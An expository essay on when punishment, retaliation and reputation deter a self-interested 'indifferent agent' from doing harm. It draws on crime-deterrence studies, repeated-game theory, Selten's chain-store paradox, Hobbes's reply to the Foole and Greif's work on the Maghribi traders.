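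The figure was larger in a study of an Italian pardon that released prisoners early. Anyone who reoffended had to serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Each 10% increase in the sentence a former prisoner faced was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that reviewed the study, pointed out another explanation. Prisoners with more time left to serve had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, and may have reoffended less because prison had harmed them less.

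Research does not show whether the most severe penalty, capital punishment, increases the homicide rate, decreases it, or has no effect. *Five Things About Deterrence*, a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, quotes the National Academy of Sciences on this point.

The evidence on certainty is stronger. In 2005 Denmark let police take DNA from almost anyone they charged with a serious offence, and within months the share of those charged who entered the national database rose from 4% to almost 40%. Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, compared people charged shortly before and shortly after the change. Registration cut reoffending within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%.

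A database also helps police catch people, which complicates the measurement because crimes that would once have gone unsolved now appear in the records. Anker and her co-authors addressed this by looking separately at charges brought too soon after the offence for a laboratory to have matched the DNA. They estimated that a 1% rise in the chance of detection reduces crime by 2.7%.

Hiring more police also reduces crime, though a 1% increase in officers has less effect than a 1% increase in the chance of arrest, presumably because it raises that chance by less than 1%. Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, used data from American cities between 1960 and 2010 to estimate that 10% more police reduce the total cost of crime by about 5%. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. According to an account that Nagin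 cites, street robbery immediately rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether a police officer is nearby, changed less. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the field in *Criminal Deterrence* and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences.

Certain punishment deters people only if they dislike the penalty. Weisburd and colleagues ran a randomized trial with people who had not paid court fines, and found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. They called this effect "the miracle of the cells". Nagin argues that short sentences deter, but that lengthening already long sentences adds little deterrence.

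Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object that researchers usually study certainty, severity and speed separately, although every punishment combines them. In Becker's formula, the effect of severity depends on certainty. If the chance of a penalty is 1%, raising the penalty by 30 units adds only 0.3 to the expected penalty, while at a chance of 50% it adds 15. For many crimes the chance is low. In 2022 only 31.8% of American victims of property crime reported it to the police, according to Doleac (2024), in *Why Crime Matters, and What to Do about It*, and police solve only some of the crimes reported to them. The weak results for severity may therefore partly reflect how seldom offenders are punished.

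Impatience could also explain why severity appears to deter weakly. Suppose a prisoner counts each year in prison as a loss of 1 and has a yearly discount factor of 0.8. A ten-year sentence is then a loss of 4.5 in today's terms and a twenty-year sentence is a loss of 4.9, so doubling the sentence adds only 11%. With a factor of 0.99, doubling it adds 90%. A taste for risk would have the same effect as impatience, and the data do not separate the two explanations well. Either way, these studies probably understate how strongly a patient, calculating agent would react to a severe penalty. Such an agent should respond to severity nearly as much as to certainty, provided it believes that someone will impose the penalty.

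### Why a threat may be empty

Police officers are paid to respond to crimes, so an offender can treat the chance of a response as fixed. A victim who loses something by responding is less predictable. Suppose the farmer would lose 5 by wrecking the mill's sluice and would recover nothing.

| What happens | Mill | Farm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mill carts its waste away | 0 | 0 |
| The mill dumps and the farmer lets it pass | +10 | −40 |
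| The mill dumps and the farmer wrecks the sluice | −20 | −45 |

If the owner were sure of a response, he would cart the waste away. But once the waste is in the river, the farmer has lost 40 whatever he does next, and responding would raise the loss to 45. A rational farmer who wants to limit his losses therefore doesn't respond. The owner can work this out, so he puts the chance of a response at zero and dumps the waste. The farmer's threat is not credible, because a threat is credible only if the person who makes it would have reason to carry it out when someone defies it.

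Courts can help by making it less expensive, or even profitable, for the victim to respond. Suppose a lawsuit costs the farmer 5 and, if he wins, makes the mill pay him 40. The farmer will sue if his chance of winning is above 12.5%, but the owner will stop dumping only if it is above 25%. Between those two figures, the farmer sues, and the owner dumps anyway despite expecting the lawsuit.

### Meeting again

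If the mill can dump every year, the farmer also has future crops to protect. Spending 5 now to wreck the sluice would be worthwhile if it saved 40 next year. But wrecking it once changes what the owner does next year only if he expects the farmer to do it again, and this year's argument against responding seems to apply next year as well.

Repeated interaction can deter harm when both sides can hurt each other. Suppose two agents that don't care about each other meet repeatedly, and each can either harm the other or hold back in every round.

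| | The other holds back | The other harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **I hold back** | I get 3 | I get 0 |
| **I harm** | I get 5 | I get 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they met once, both would harm and get 1. Now let each adopt the rule of holding back until the other does harm, and of harming in every round after that. With a discount factor d, holding back for ever is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

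and harming now is worth 5 today followed by 1 in every later round, or

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which gives

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So an agent that does not care about the other will refrain from harming it if a gain next round is worth at least half as much to it as the same gain now. The threat is also credible, because an agent that expects the other to harm it in every future round gets 1 by harming in return and 0 by holding back.

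The discount factor must reflect both the agent's impatience and the chance that the relationship will end. If an agent's own factor is 0.9 but it has only a 50% chance of meeting its partner again, the effective factor is 0.45, and it cheats. Travellers, failing firms and politicians in their last months of office may be patient and still have little to lose if a particular partner retaliates.

Permanent retaliation is also drastic, since one misunderstanding permanently ends cooperation. A milder rule is to retaliate for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again, but this deters cheating only if the agents are somewhat more patient. In this game, a cheater gains an extra 2 immediately and loses 2 in each round of retaliation. One round therefore doesn't deter any agent that discounts the future at all, while two rounds deter agents with a discount factor of at least 0.62, and three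 rounds deter those with a discount factor of at least 0.54.

The threat of retaliation also fails to deter harm if agents forgive too easily. After a betrayal, both sides would do better by returning to peace at once than by going through with retaliation, so if they can talk, they may agree to skip it. But then the cheat keeps the extra 2 and loses nothing, and an agent that foresees the reconciliation will cheat again.

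### Peace is only one of the possibilities

The calculation shows that two indifferent agents can keep the peace, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. If each expects the other to harm it in every round, both do best by harming too, however patient they are.

Many more possibilities lie between these two. Each player has a minimum payoff that the others cannot push it below if it plays well. In this game the minimum is 1, because an agent that always harms gets at least 1 whatever the other does. According to the folk theorem in its usual form, if the players are patient enough, stable behaviour can produce any pattern of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives every player more than its minimum. Behaviour is stable if no player gains by departing from it alone.

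The theorem covers extortion as well as peace. For example, one agent might harm the other in every second round while the victim always holds back, with both harming for ever if either breaks the pattern. The extortioner averages (5 + 3)/2 = 4 per round and the victim averages (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. Rebelling would leave the victim with only 1 per round, so it submits. With these payoffs, the arrangement is stable when the discount factor is above about 0.84. The extortioner's threat is then as credible as the threat that kept the peace in the earlier example.

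The mathematics gives no reason to expect the pattern in which nobody does harm over the others. Which pattern the players settle into depends on what they expect of each other, and custom, law or an early show of strength may determine those expectations. Patience therefore makes an indifferent agent easier to deter, but it also makes the agent better at extorting others and more likely to submit to extortion.

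### When the end is in sight

This deterrence depends on another round always being possible. Suppose both players know that they will meet exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither can be punished later, so each harms the other. Since they will do this whatever happens in the ninth round, the threat of retaliation cannot deter harm in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two rational players who both know all this will harm each other from the start. If the end is uncertain, retaliation can still deter harm as long as the chance of another round stays high enough.

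In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), the economist Reinhard Selten devised a game to show why he found the conclusion hard to believe. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

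In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to scare off, so it shares the market. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not scare off the last competitor, and the chain shares there too. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* extends this reasoning back to the first town, so the chain shares in all 20 towns and earns 20 × 2 = 40. Common sense, by contrast, suggests fighting the early entrants to scare off the rest. If the chain fought in the first three towns and the other 17 competitors stayed out, it would earn 17 × 5 = 85.

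Selten thought the logic was sound but that hardly anyone would act on it. He took this as a sign that a theory of human decisions has to allow for limited rationality. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that each player should assign a probability to every later choice instead of assuming that the others will reason perfectly. A competitor that thinks a price war is at least 50% likely would then be right to stay out.

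### A reputation for toughness

In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt is enough to make the threat credible. Trockel (1986) places their work among the replies to Selten's paradox in the debate over whether such threats can be credible.

Suppose competitors think there is a 1% chance that the chain's owner is a brawler who fights every entrant whatever it costs him. An ordinary owner has a reason to imitate a brawler, because the first time he shares a market, everyone learns that he is ordinary and every remaining competitor comes in. So he fights while many towns are still to come. Competitors foresee this and stay out, even though each of them is 99% sure that he is ordinary.

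A competitor stays out if the chance of a price war is above one half. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, competitors stay out when n towns are left, including the current one, if the initial doubt is greater than (1/2)ⁿ. A doubt of 1% is greater than (1/2)⁷, which is about 0.8%, but less than (1/2)⁶, which is about 1.6%. Competitors therefore stay out of the first 14 of the 20 towns, until six are left.

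The farmer can use the same strategy if 20 mills upstream decide in turn whether to dump. A chance of response above one third deters each mill, so (1/3)ⁿ replaces (1/2)ⁿ. If the mills initially believe there is a 1% chance that he is vengeful, that is enough to deter the first 16. To maintain this reputation, he must pay 5 to wreck the sluice of any of those mills that dumps by mistake, although this does nothing for that year's crop.

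A reputation for retaliating protects victims best when they face many possible attackers and respond publicly. It does little for someone who expects to meet one attacker once. A protection racket can use such a reputation just as well as a victim can, since a gang that burns down one shop may get the other shops on the street to pay.

### Tying one's own hands

A victim with no reputation can try to make the response automatic. The farmer might install a device that breaks the sluice whenever the water turns foul and that nobody can switch off. He then has no decision to make after the offence, so it doesn't matter whether he would have a reason to respond. The device can deter the owner only if the owner knows about it. The farmer also has to accept that it will break the sluice even when somebody else fouls the river.

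A bond can also make the farmer's threat credible, without machinery. Suppose he leaves 6 with a neighbour, who may keep it if the farmer ever lets an offence pass. Wrecking the sluice costs him 5 and doing nothing now costs him 6, so his threat to wreck it is credible. If the threat succeeds, he loses neither sum. But the farmer and the neighbour could both gain by renegotiating. Once the mill has dumped, the farmer would rather hand over 3 and do nothing than spend 5 on the sluice, and the neighbour would rather take 3 than get nothing. The mill's owner can expect them to make a deal unless the neighbour refuses to bargain.

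Anger also gives people a built-in commitment device. Once the mill has dumped its waste, an angry farmer gives the owner's welfare a negative weight. Wrecking the sluice costs the farmer 5 and the owner 30, so it is worth doing if the weight is below −5/30, or about −0.17. That is less than half the spite needed to turn down $3 out of $10 in the ultimatum game. An owner who knows that the farmer has a temper will cart the waste away, so the farmer will seldom have reason to get angry.

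The indifferent agent does not get angry, so it is an easier target than an ordinary person, at least for someone who will meet it only once. But anger has drawbacks as a strategy, since accidents can provoke it and it often lasts after it has stopped being useful.

### Intending what it would be irrational to do

An agent with neither anger nor a machine to make it retaliate might decide firmly in advance to do so. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by truly intending to strike back, because its rival would discover a bluff through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, striking back would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out the human race. Kavka argues that, paradoxically, it could be right to form the intention to strike back although it would be wrong to carry it out.

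If a nuclear exchange would be suicidal, retaliating is irrational for anyone who wants to survive. But intending to retaliate may be the best way to survive, because the intention deters the attack. So it can be rational to intend to retaliate even when retaliating would be irrational.

People usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want what it will bring. An intention to post a letter, for example, has little use apart from getting the letter posted. But an intention to retaliate if harmed deters only through its effect on someone else beforehand, and that is its whole benefit. If it works, the person who holds it never has to retaliate.

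Kavka went on to argue that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention to retaliate even if it wanted to. It can promise itself that it will retaliate, but it knows that when the time comes it will have conclusive reasons not to. Someone who craves revenge can form the intention without this difficulty. Kavka credits the economist Thomas Schelling, among others, with the related point that being irrational or having fewer options can help someone deter an attack.

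Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, argues the opposite, that fully rational agents can form and keep these intentions. David Gauthier went further for a time and argued that carrying them out could also be rational. Kavka's position seems more plausible for the farmer who has to pay 5. If he reconsiders after the dumping, he will find no reason to spend the money, and if he cannot reconsider, his intention works like the device on the sluice.

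The paradox matters only when a bluff would fail, and Kavka admitted that bluffing is usually promising. A farmer who can hide his intentions doesn't need to decide whether he would really retaliate. The problem is more serious for agents whose intentions others can easily read, and for governments that decide in committee and leak their plans.

### Safety for those who comply

A believable threat can still fail if the other side expects to suffer whatever it does. Schelling pointed out that someone who threatens to shoot a man if he takes another step must also convince him that he won't be shot if he stands still, because otherwise the man has no reason to stop.

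For the mill owner, what counts is the difference that dumping makes. Let p be the chance of a penalty of 30 if he dumps, and r the chance of the same penalty if he does not, perhaps because the farmer blames him for every dead fish. Carting the waste away is better only when

(p − r) × 30 > 10

If the farmer never punishes an innocent mill, p must be above 33% to deter the owner. If he punishes an innocent mill 20% of the time, p must be above 53%. If he does so 70% of the time, even certain punishment for dumping cannot deter the owner. So if the farmer becomes angrier and less careful, his threats can become more believable and still stop deterring the owner.

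Boston's Operation Ceasefire applied this principle to street gangs. Police called gang members to meetings and warned them that if any member committed serious violence, the authorities would pull "every lever" against the whole gang, including prosecutions for unrelated offences such as drug dealing. A gang that stopped shooting could expect to avoid this crackdown. Nagin describes the operation as an attempt to raise the certainty and severity of punishment, but only in response to violence.

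Many cities copied the idea, which criminologists call focused deterrence. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026) pooled 50 evaluations in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* and found that crime fell by 23% relative to comparison groups. In the nine randomized trials, which are less prone to bias, it fell by 16%. Programmes against gang violence reduced crime the most. Focused deterrence programmes also offer social services and involve the local community, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the threat and the assurance.

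### Making harm fail

An indifferent agent does harm when it expects to gain more than it loses. Punishment deters a burglar by increasing what he can expect to lose, while a lock deters him by reducing what he can expect to gain. A lock also avoids the problem of the empty threat, because its owner pays for it beforehand and nobody has to decide, when the burglar arrives, whether resisting is worth the trouble.

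Nagin distinguishes between police as "apprehension agents", who catch offenders after a crime, and as "sentinels", whose presence stops the crime from happening. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from the sentinel role. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd ran a randomized experiment there that roughly doubled patrols at some of these hot spots. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with the hot spots that didn't get extra patrols. In a wider set of nine such evaluations, seven found significant reductions, and none of the evidence suggested that much crime had moved to nearby areas.

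How a victim can make harm fail depends on why the agent does it. If the farmer puts a filter on his water intake, his crop is safe, but the indifferent owner keeps dumping waste because he still saves 10. To stop him, the farmer would have to remove that saving, for example with a gate that sends the waste back into the mill's yard. The filter would be enough to stop an owner who polluted the river to make the farmer sell his land cheaply, since that plan works only if the crop dies.

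## When does concern for reputation deter harm?

A victim who is too weak to retaliate may have some protection, because other people may stop dealing with whoever harmed him. This is often easier than retaliating, since they only have to take their business elsewhere. An indifferent agent cares about its reputation only to the extent that it affects what other people do.

### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

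The best-known argument that concern for reputation is enough to keep people honest comes from the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, which is online as Standard Ebooks' *Of Other Laws of Nature*. Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks there is no such thing as justice. The Foole keeps his covenants, which are agreements that at least one side has to carry out later, when doing so benefits him, and breaks them when it doesn't. If a neighbour guarded his hut last night in return for the same service tonight, the Foole has already had the benefit and would only lose sleep by keeping his word.

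Hobbes argues that deceiving one's allies is bad reasoning even for someone who thinks only of himself. Without a government, nobody can survive on his own strength, so everyone needs allies. If a man thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies, others will accept him only by mistake, and he cannot count on their mistakes. Deceiving them is therefore unwise even if he happens to get away with it.

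Hobbes's argument can work even when detection is unlikely, because the penalty is so large. If the Foole gains 30 by breaking a covenant but loses 1,000 if he is discovered and his allies abandon him, any chance of discovery above 3% is enough to deter him. At 1%, however, his expected loss is only 10, so he does better by breaking it. Gregory Kavka objects that the breach is therefore reasonable whenever the chance of discovery is small enough and the gain is large enough. Robson (2015) calls this the most compelling objection in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*. Michael Green puts it more bluntly in his Pomona College class notes, *Hobbes on the laws of nature*, where he says that the Foole asked what he should do if he could get away with it, and Hobbes answered that he would not get away with it.

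*Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation* (Kiesselbach 2010) surveys the main attempts by Hobbes's defenders to close this gap. Aloysius Martinich thinks the argument relies on God's command as well as on prudence, in which case it would not move an unbeliever who does not care about others. Kinch Hoekstra thinks Hobbes meant to show only that it is foolish to announce that one breaks covenants, or to break them so openly that it amounts to an announcement. That claim is very plausible, but it gives the Foole no reason to avoid breaking covenants discreetly.

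Kavka offered Hobbes a better defence, arguing that when a mistake could be fatal and the odds are unclear, it may be wiser to follow a rule of keeping covenants than to judge each case separately. Darwall, in *History of Modern Ethics*, compares judging case by case to playing Russian roulette for prizes with a gun that has many chambers. If others can tell what sort of person someone is, becoming a covenant-keeper may also be the only reliable way to be known as one. Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, similarly reads Hobbes's reply as an unfinished argument that it can be prudent to stop oneself from being fully prudent later. These arguments work best for agents that judge risks badly or whose characters are easy to read, so an agent that estimates its chances well and hides its reasoning has less reason to follow the rule.

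Robson also counts guilt as a reason not to cheat, though an indifferent agent presumably does not feel it. But he points out that someone who stops feeling guilty will break more covenants, and each breach is another chance to be caught. If each breach carries a 5% chance of being caught, the Foole is more likely than not to be caught by his fourteenth. This is a good reason to cheat rarely, and only for large gains.

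Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes knew that his reply was weak. The Latin edition of 1668 leaves out the words implying that the covenant-breaker declares himself, and neither edition asks what happens if he is safe. (Hoekstra noticed the same omission and took it for a minor adjustment.)

Jean Hampton objected that the reply proves too much. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Hobbes's Laws of Nature* (2010), Alice has agreed to exchange her horse for Bill's cow. If it is always rational for Bill to hand over the cow once he has the horse, Alice can safely go first, and people can trade peacefully without a government. That would conflict with Hobbes's attempt to prove that they need one, but it suggests that reputation can sometimes restrain an indifferent agent without police or courts.

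### Twenty partners

Concern for reputation deters harm only if other people would learn of the harm, infer from it how the agent would treat them, and gain by avoiding or punishing the agent. If they do not care about others either, they will not avoid or punish the agent for the victim's sake.

Suppose a trader has 20 partners, and his business with each is worth 1 a year to him. He can gain 30 now by cheating one of them. His discount factor is 0.9, so losing a partner from next year onwards costs him

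0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9

The cheated partner leaves, which reduces the gain to 21. The other 19 partners are worth 9 each, or 171 in total, so cheating leaves him worse off if more than 21/171, or about 12%, of them hear about it and leave. He still comes out 3 ahead if two of them leave, but ends up 6 behind if three do.

Even this small share of partners may not leave, because they must first hear about the cheating, conclude that they are at risk, and find another trader. If each step halves the number, 12.5% leave, which is only just enough to deter the trader. If the share that hears falls to 40%, only 10% leave and the trader cheats.

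Patience matters a great deal here, as it did for retaliation.

| Trader's discount factor | Cost of losing one partner | Share of the other 19 that must leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 19 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 34% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 100% |

If his discount factor is below 0.6, the trader cheats even if all his partners would leave. He also cheats if he has too few partners. With a discount factor of 0.9 and only three partners, for example, he would lose 27 if they all left, which is less than he gains by cheating.

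The sums also assume that the trader cannot replace the partners he loses. If he could move to another town under a new name and have 20 new partners after one year without any, his total loss would be only 20 × 0.9 = 18. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the theory, describes this problem in online markets, where a seller with bad ratings can often rejoin under another name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that people can limit the damage by making newcomers "pay dues", which means trading on poor terms until they have established themselves. Anyone who takes a new name then has to accept those terms, but so does an honest newcomer.

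### Punishment among strangers

A community can sometimes stay cooperative without word of mouth. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which each person knows only their own experience.

Suppose the people of a town pair off at random each round and cannot recognize one another. They play the same game as the two agents who met repeatedly, in which harming someone who holds back yields 5 instead of 3, but mutual harm yields only 1. Each person holds back until somebody harms him, and then harms everyone he meets because he cannot identify the culprit. His new victims do the same, so the number of people doing harm roughly doubles each round at first, and eventually the person who started it meets partners who harm him too.

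In a town of 1,000, about two thirds of the people are doing harm after ten rounds. The agent who first did harm gains for most of that time and loses afterward, so the eventual loss deters only patient agents. With these payoffs, the discount factor must be at least about 0.93, compared with 0.5 when the same two agents meet in every round. Because harm spreads by doubling, deterrence requires only slightly more patience in a much larger town. In a town of a million, harm takes about 20 rounds to spread to most people, and the discount factor must be at least about 0.965.

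Victims may not want to carry out the punishment. The first victim knows that nearly everyone else is still holding back, so if he is patient, he may prefer to accept the loss and keep the town peaceful a little longer. A harsher punishment does more to deter the original harm, but it also gives him more reason to slow its spread. In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison proved that if people are patient enough, some intermediate severity deters the original harm and still leaves victims willing to punish, as Northwestern University's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains. For example, a public lottery might occasionally determine that everyone should forget the past and start again. This also prevents one accidental harm from ruining the town permanently.

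Wolitzky suspects that these results are too good to be true, and his work with Takuo Sugaya gives a convincing reason. Suppose each of the 1,000 people in a town has a 1% chance of being someone who harms everybody, whatever happens. There will usually be between 4 and 16 such people. If an ordinary agent starts harming everyone too, the town looks as if it had one more of them. Other people's behaviour cannot depend much on whether there are 10 or 11, so he loses very little by doing harm. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that, however patient people are, average payoffs in such a town fall as its population grows, towards what people would get if everybody did harm.

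Gossip can make cooperation possible again when any given pair meets too rarely for recognizing each other to be enough. If partners tell each other what they know about everyone else before they deal, people can punish the culprit instead of the whole town.

But people need a reason to pass on what they know, and to tell the truth. Until 2008, buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay could give each other negative ratings. Gary Bolton and his colleagues found that sellers in 2006 and 2007 often rated a buyer shortly after the buyer rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. Cheated buyers therefore had some reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving negative ratings, probably because of such reprisals. In a theoretical model, Nageeb Ali and David Miller found that a community can induce people to report offenders truthfully if it shuns offenders for a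 while, but not if it shuns them for ever. So permanent shunning may deter less than temporary shunning, because fewer people hear about the offence.

### Why bystanders join in

A merchant who hears that an agent has cheated somebody else may not want to punish him if he is cheap and capable, because dropping him would cost the merchant money. Matthew Jackson and his co-authors found the same problem in a model, also described by Wolitzky, in which people exchange favours with their friends. The strongest threat in the model is that anyone who refuses one favour loses all his friends. But the friends he has not let down still gain by exchanging favours with him, so they may carry on. Like the farmer's threat to wreck the sluice, this threat may not be believed, because carrying it out would hurt the people who make it.

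The economic historian Avner Greif found a way that bystanders could gain by helping to punish a cheat. He studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They needed agents in distant ports to sell their goods, and an agent could steal the goods or lie about the price. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) describes merchants who share information and refuse to hire anyone who has cheated one of them.

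A small example shows why refusing can be in each merchant's interest. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 45, after which he earns nothing from this trade again. An honest agent earns a wage of w a year and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each year there is a 20% chance that his merchant stops needing him for reasons unconnected with his conduct. An agent with a clean record then finds another merchant at once, so staying honest is worth

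w/(1 − 0.9) = 10w

and a wage of 4.5 is enough to stop him stealing. A known cheat whom nobody else will hire has only his present job to lose. Staying honest is worth

w/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.6w

to him, and his wage would have to be 12.6. Every merchant therefore prefers the agent with the clean record, even if the two have exactly the same character and the merchant cares nothing about the earlier victim.

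This deterrent works only if merchants expect each other to avoid hiring a cheat. If they expected others to hire him, he would have as much to lose by cheating again as anyone else and would cost no more to hire, so a merchant he had not cheated would have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks the Maghribis expected each other to avoid cheats, while the merchants of Genoa in the next century expected others to hire them, which is partly why the Genoese relied more on courts.

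The Maghribis had another way to encourage bystanders to punish cheats. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) quotes a passage by Greif saying that if a cheat later traded on his own account, an agent who cheated him did not count as a cheat. Traders who did not care about others would find this punishment attractive. Hobbes would have disapproved, since he thought it unreasonable to break faith even with people who habitually break it.

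### Did it work for the Maghribis?

The evidence comes from letters that survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. The clearest case in *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a merchant in Jerusalem whom people accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that nobody had ever been repudiated as much as he had, and wrote in another letter that no one in those lands would become his partner. The historian Jessica Goldberg found that he cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

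Another trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold a business associate's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the difference, although the law did not require it and he planned to do less business with the man. Greif infers that Khallūf was protecting his reputation with everyone else.

Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the Maghribis also used Jewish and Muslim courts, and that none of Greif's examples showed a "coalition" at work. Greif replied that he had never denied the use of courts, and that some of the objections rested on poor translations. For instance, he said that the word translated as "court" in Abūn's letter meant any place where people gather. Greif has the stronger argument about Abūn's case, but the size and organization of the group are harder to establish from a few letters. The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests. In a later version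 of the critique, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements.

In *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, Bernstein (2019) used more than 200 of the letters to explain how news could have travelled without every trader knowing everything. Traders in each port knew one another well, and a few ties between ports carried the important information. This arrangement takes much less effort than keeping every trader informed about every other, and she argues that it can support trade even when the information is unreliable.

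Unreliable information does weaken the deterrent, though. If Abūn was innocent, his fellow traders punished him for something he hadn't done, and the more often that happens, the less an agent gains by being honest. The Maghribis seem to have had some protection against false accusations, because accusers had reputations too. When one trader complained publicly about his agent in Tunisia, people who owed the agent money withheld it. But the leader of the local Jewish community reassured the agent that people would remember the accuser had made such complaints before.

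The letters show that traders worried about what merchants they had not cheated would think of them. But the traders may also have cared about each other, since they shared a religion and many were friends or relatives.

Reputation can similarly help people borrow. Dean Karlan and his colleagues studied two shantytown communities in Lima, where people with no property to pledge borrow from friends and friends of friends. The borrower's "collateral" is the friendships he would lose by not repaying. If A borrows from C through their common friend B, the amount A can credibly promise to repay depends on the weaker of the two friendships. The survey data were broadly consistent with this.

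### Why reputations fade

A merchant in Cairo who received a low price for his pepper could not tell whether his agent had lied or the market had been poor. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that this kind of uncertainty limits how long a reputation can last.

For example, a restaurant's customers might each eat there once, after reading the earlier reviews. They think the owner may be scrupulous and always use fresh fish, or ordinary and use stale fish when it pays. Fresh fish makes a good meal 90% of the time and stale fish 60%, so customers can't be sure from a bad meal that the fish was stale.

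An ordinary owner cannot imitate the scrupulous type forever. If customers were sure that even an ordinary owner would use fresh fish today, they could not infer his type from a bad meal. A bad meal would then not hurt his reputation, so he would use stale fish to save money. So he will use stale fish at least some of the time, and customers will eventually learn his type from the reviews.

The owner is tempted to start using stale fish when his reputation is good, because one bad meal does little damage to it. Suppose customers are 99% sure that he is scrupulous and believe that an ordinary owner always uses stale fish. After one bad meal they are still 96% sure. If they had been only 50% sure, the same meal would have brought them down to 20%. But the losses add up. After 20 meals with stale fish, of which 8 turn out bad, customers are only about 16% sure.

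If customers could see into the kitchen, they would catch a cook the first time he used stale fish, and he could keep a good reputation permanently by never using any. His reputation fades because they have only imperfect evidence of what he does. Even then, the decline may be slow. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown earlier that a sufficiently patient agent can expect to do nearly as well overall as if it were committed to good conduct.

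Cripps and his co-authors' result also applies only to reputations that depend on doubt about what type of agent one is facing. In one of their examples, an agent that everybody knows to be ordinary still behaves well half the time, because its partners respond to the latest result. The doubt can also be renewed. If restaurants sometimes change hands without anyone noticing, customers never become certain that the owner is ordinary, and a new run of good meals can restore his reputation. Cripps and his co-authors suggest that models of lasting reputations need some way of renewing doubt like this.

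### Harm that tells partners nothing

Partners want to know how the agent will treat them, and its treatment of other people may be poor evidence of that. Suppose the trader with 20 partners robs a passing pedlar who does business with none of them. Partners who already believed he was indifferent learn almost nothing from this, because robbing the pedlar was safe for him, whereas he might lose the other 19 partners if he cheated one.

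Partners who thought the trader might have scruples learn something when he robs them, but perhaps not enough to make them leave. Suppose a partner makes 5 on each deal, and in one deal out of 25 the trader has a chance to take 100 from him without losing anyone else's business. Only an indifferent trader would take it. If the partner thinks there is a 50% chance that the trader is indifferent, he expects to lose 2 per deal to robbery. After being robbed, he is certain that the trader is indifferent and expects to lose 4 per deal. He stays because he still expects to gain 1 per deal overall.

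Some harms to strangers give the trader's partners more reason to fear for themselves. If he had cheated the pedlar with false weights, they might worry that he used the same weights on them. A violent temper would worry them too, because it could lead him to harm them even when he had an interest in keeping their business. But if he coolly chose a victim with no friends in town, they would have little reason to stop trading with him, even if the crime shocked them.

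Hobbes's reply to the Foole has the same limitation. In *Of Other Laws of Nature* he defines injustice as breaking a covenant, so the agent cannot do an injustice to someone with whom it has made no covenant. His example is a servant who disobeys an order to give money to a stranger. The stranger goes without the money, but the servant has wronged only the master, whom he had promised to obey. Allies who want to rely on each other have reason to expel a man who breaks his word to one of them. They may have no reason to expel a man who robs outsiders, and they have a reason to keep him if he shares what he takes.

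Some evidence from Africa fits this pattern. In western Kenya, Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty found that school committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees. They concluded that people can apply social sanctions within ethnic groups but not across them. In an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, James Habyarimana and his colleagues asked people to share money with someone else. When the recipient could not see who was giving, people were no more generous to their own ethnic group than to others. When the recipient could see, they gave their own group substantially more. Wolitzky reads this as fear of punishment from within the group. The experiment measured generosity, and refusing a gift is not harm in the sense used here, but the same fear would presumably discourage people from harming members of their own group more than anyone else.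 (Investors' reactions to firms that harm outsiders provide a more direct test.)

### A reputation for ruthlessness

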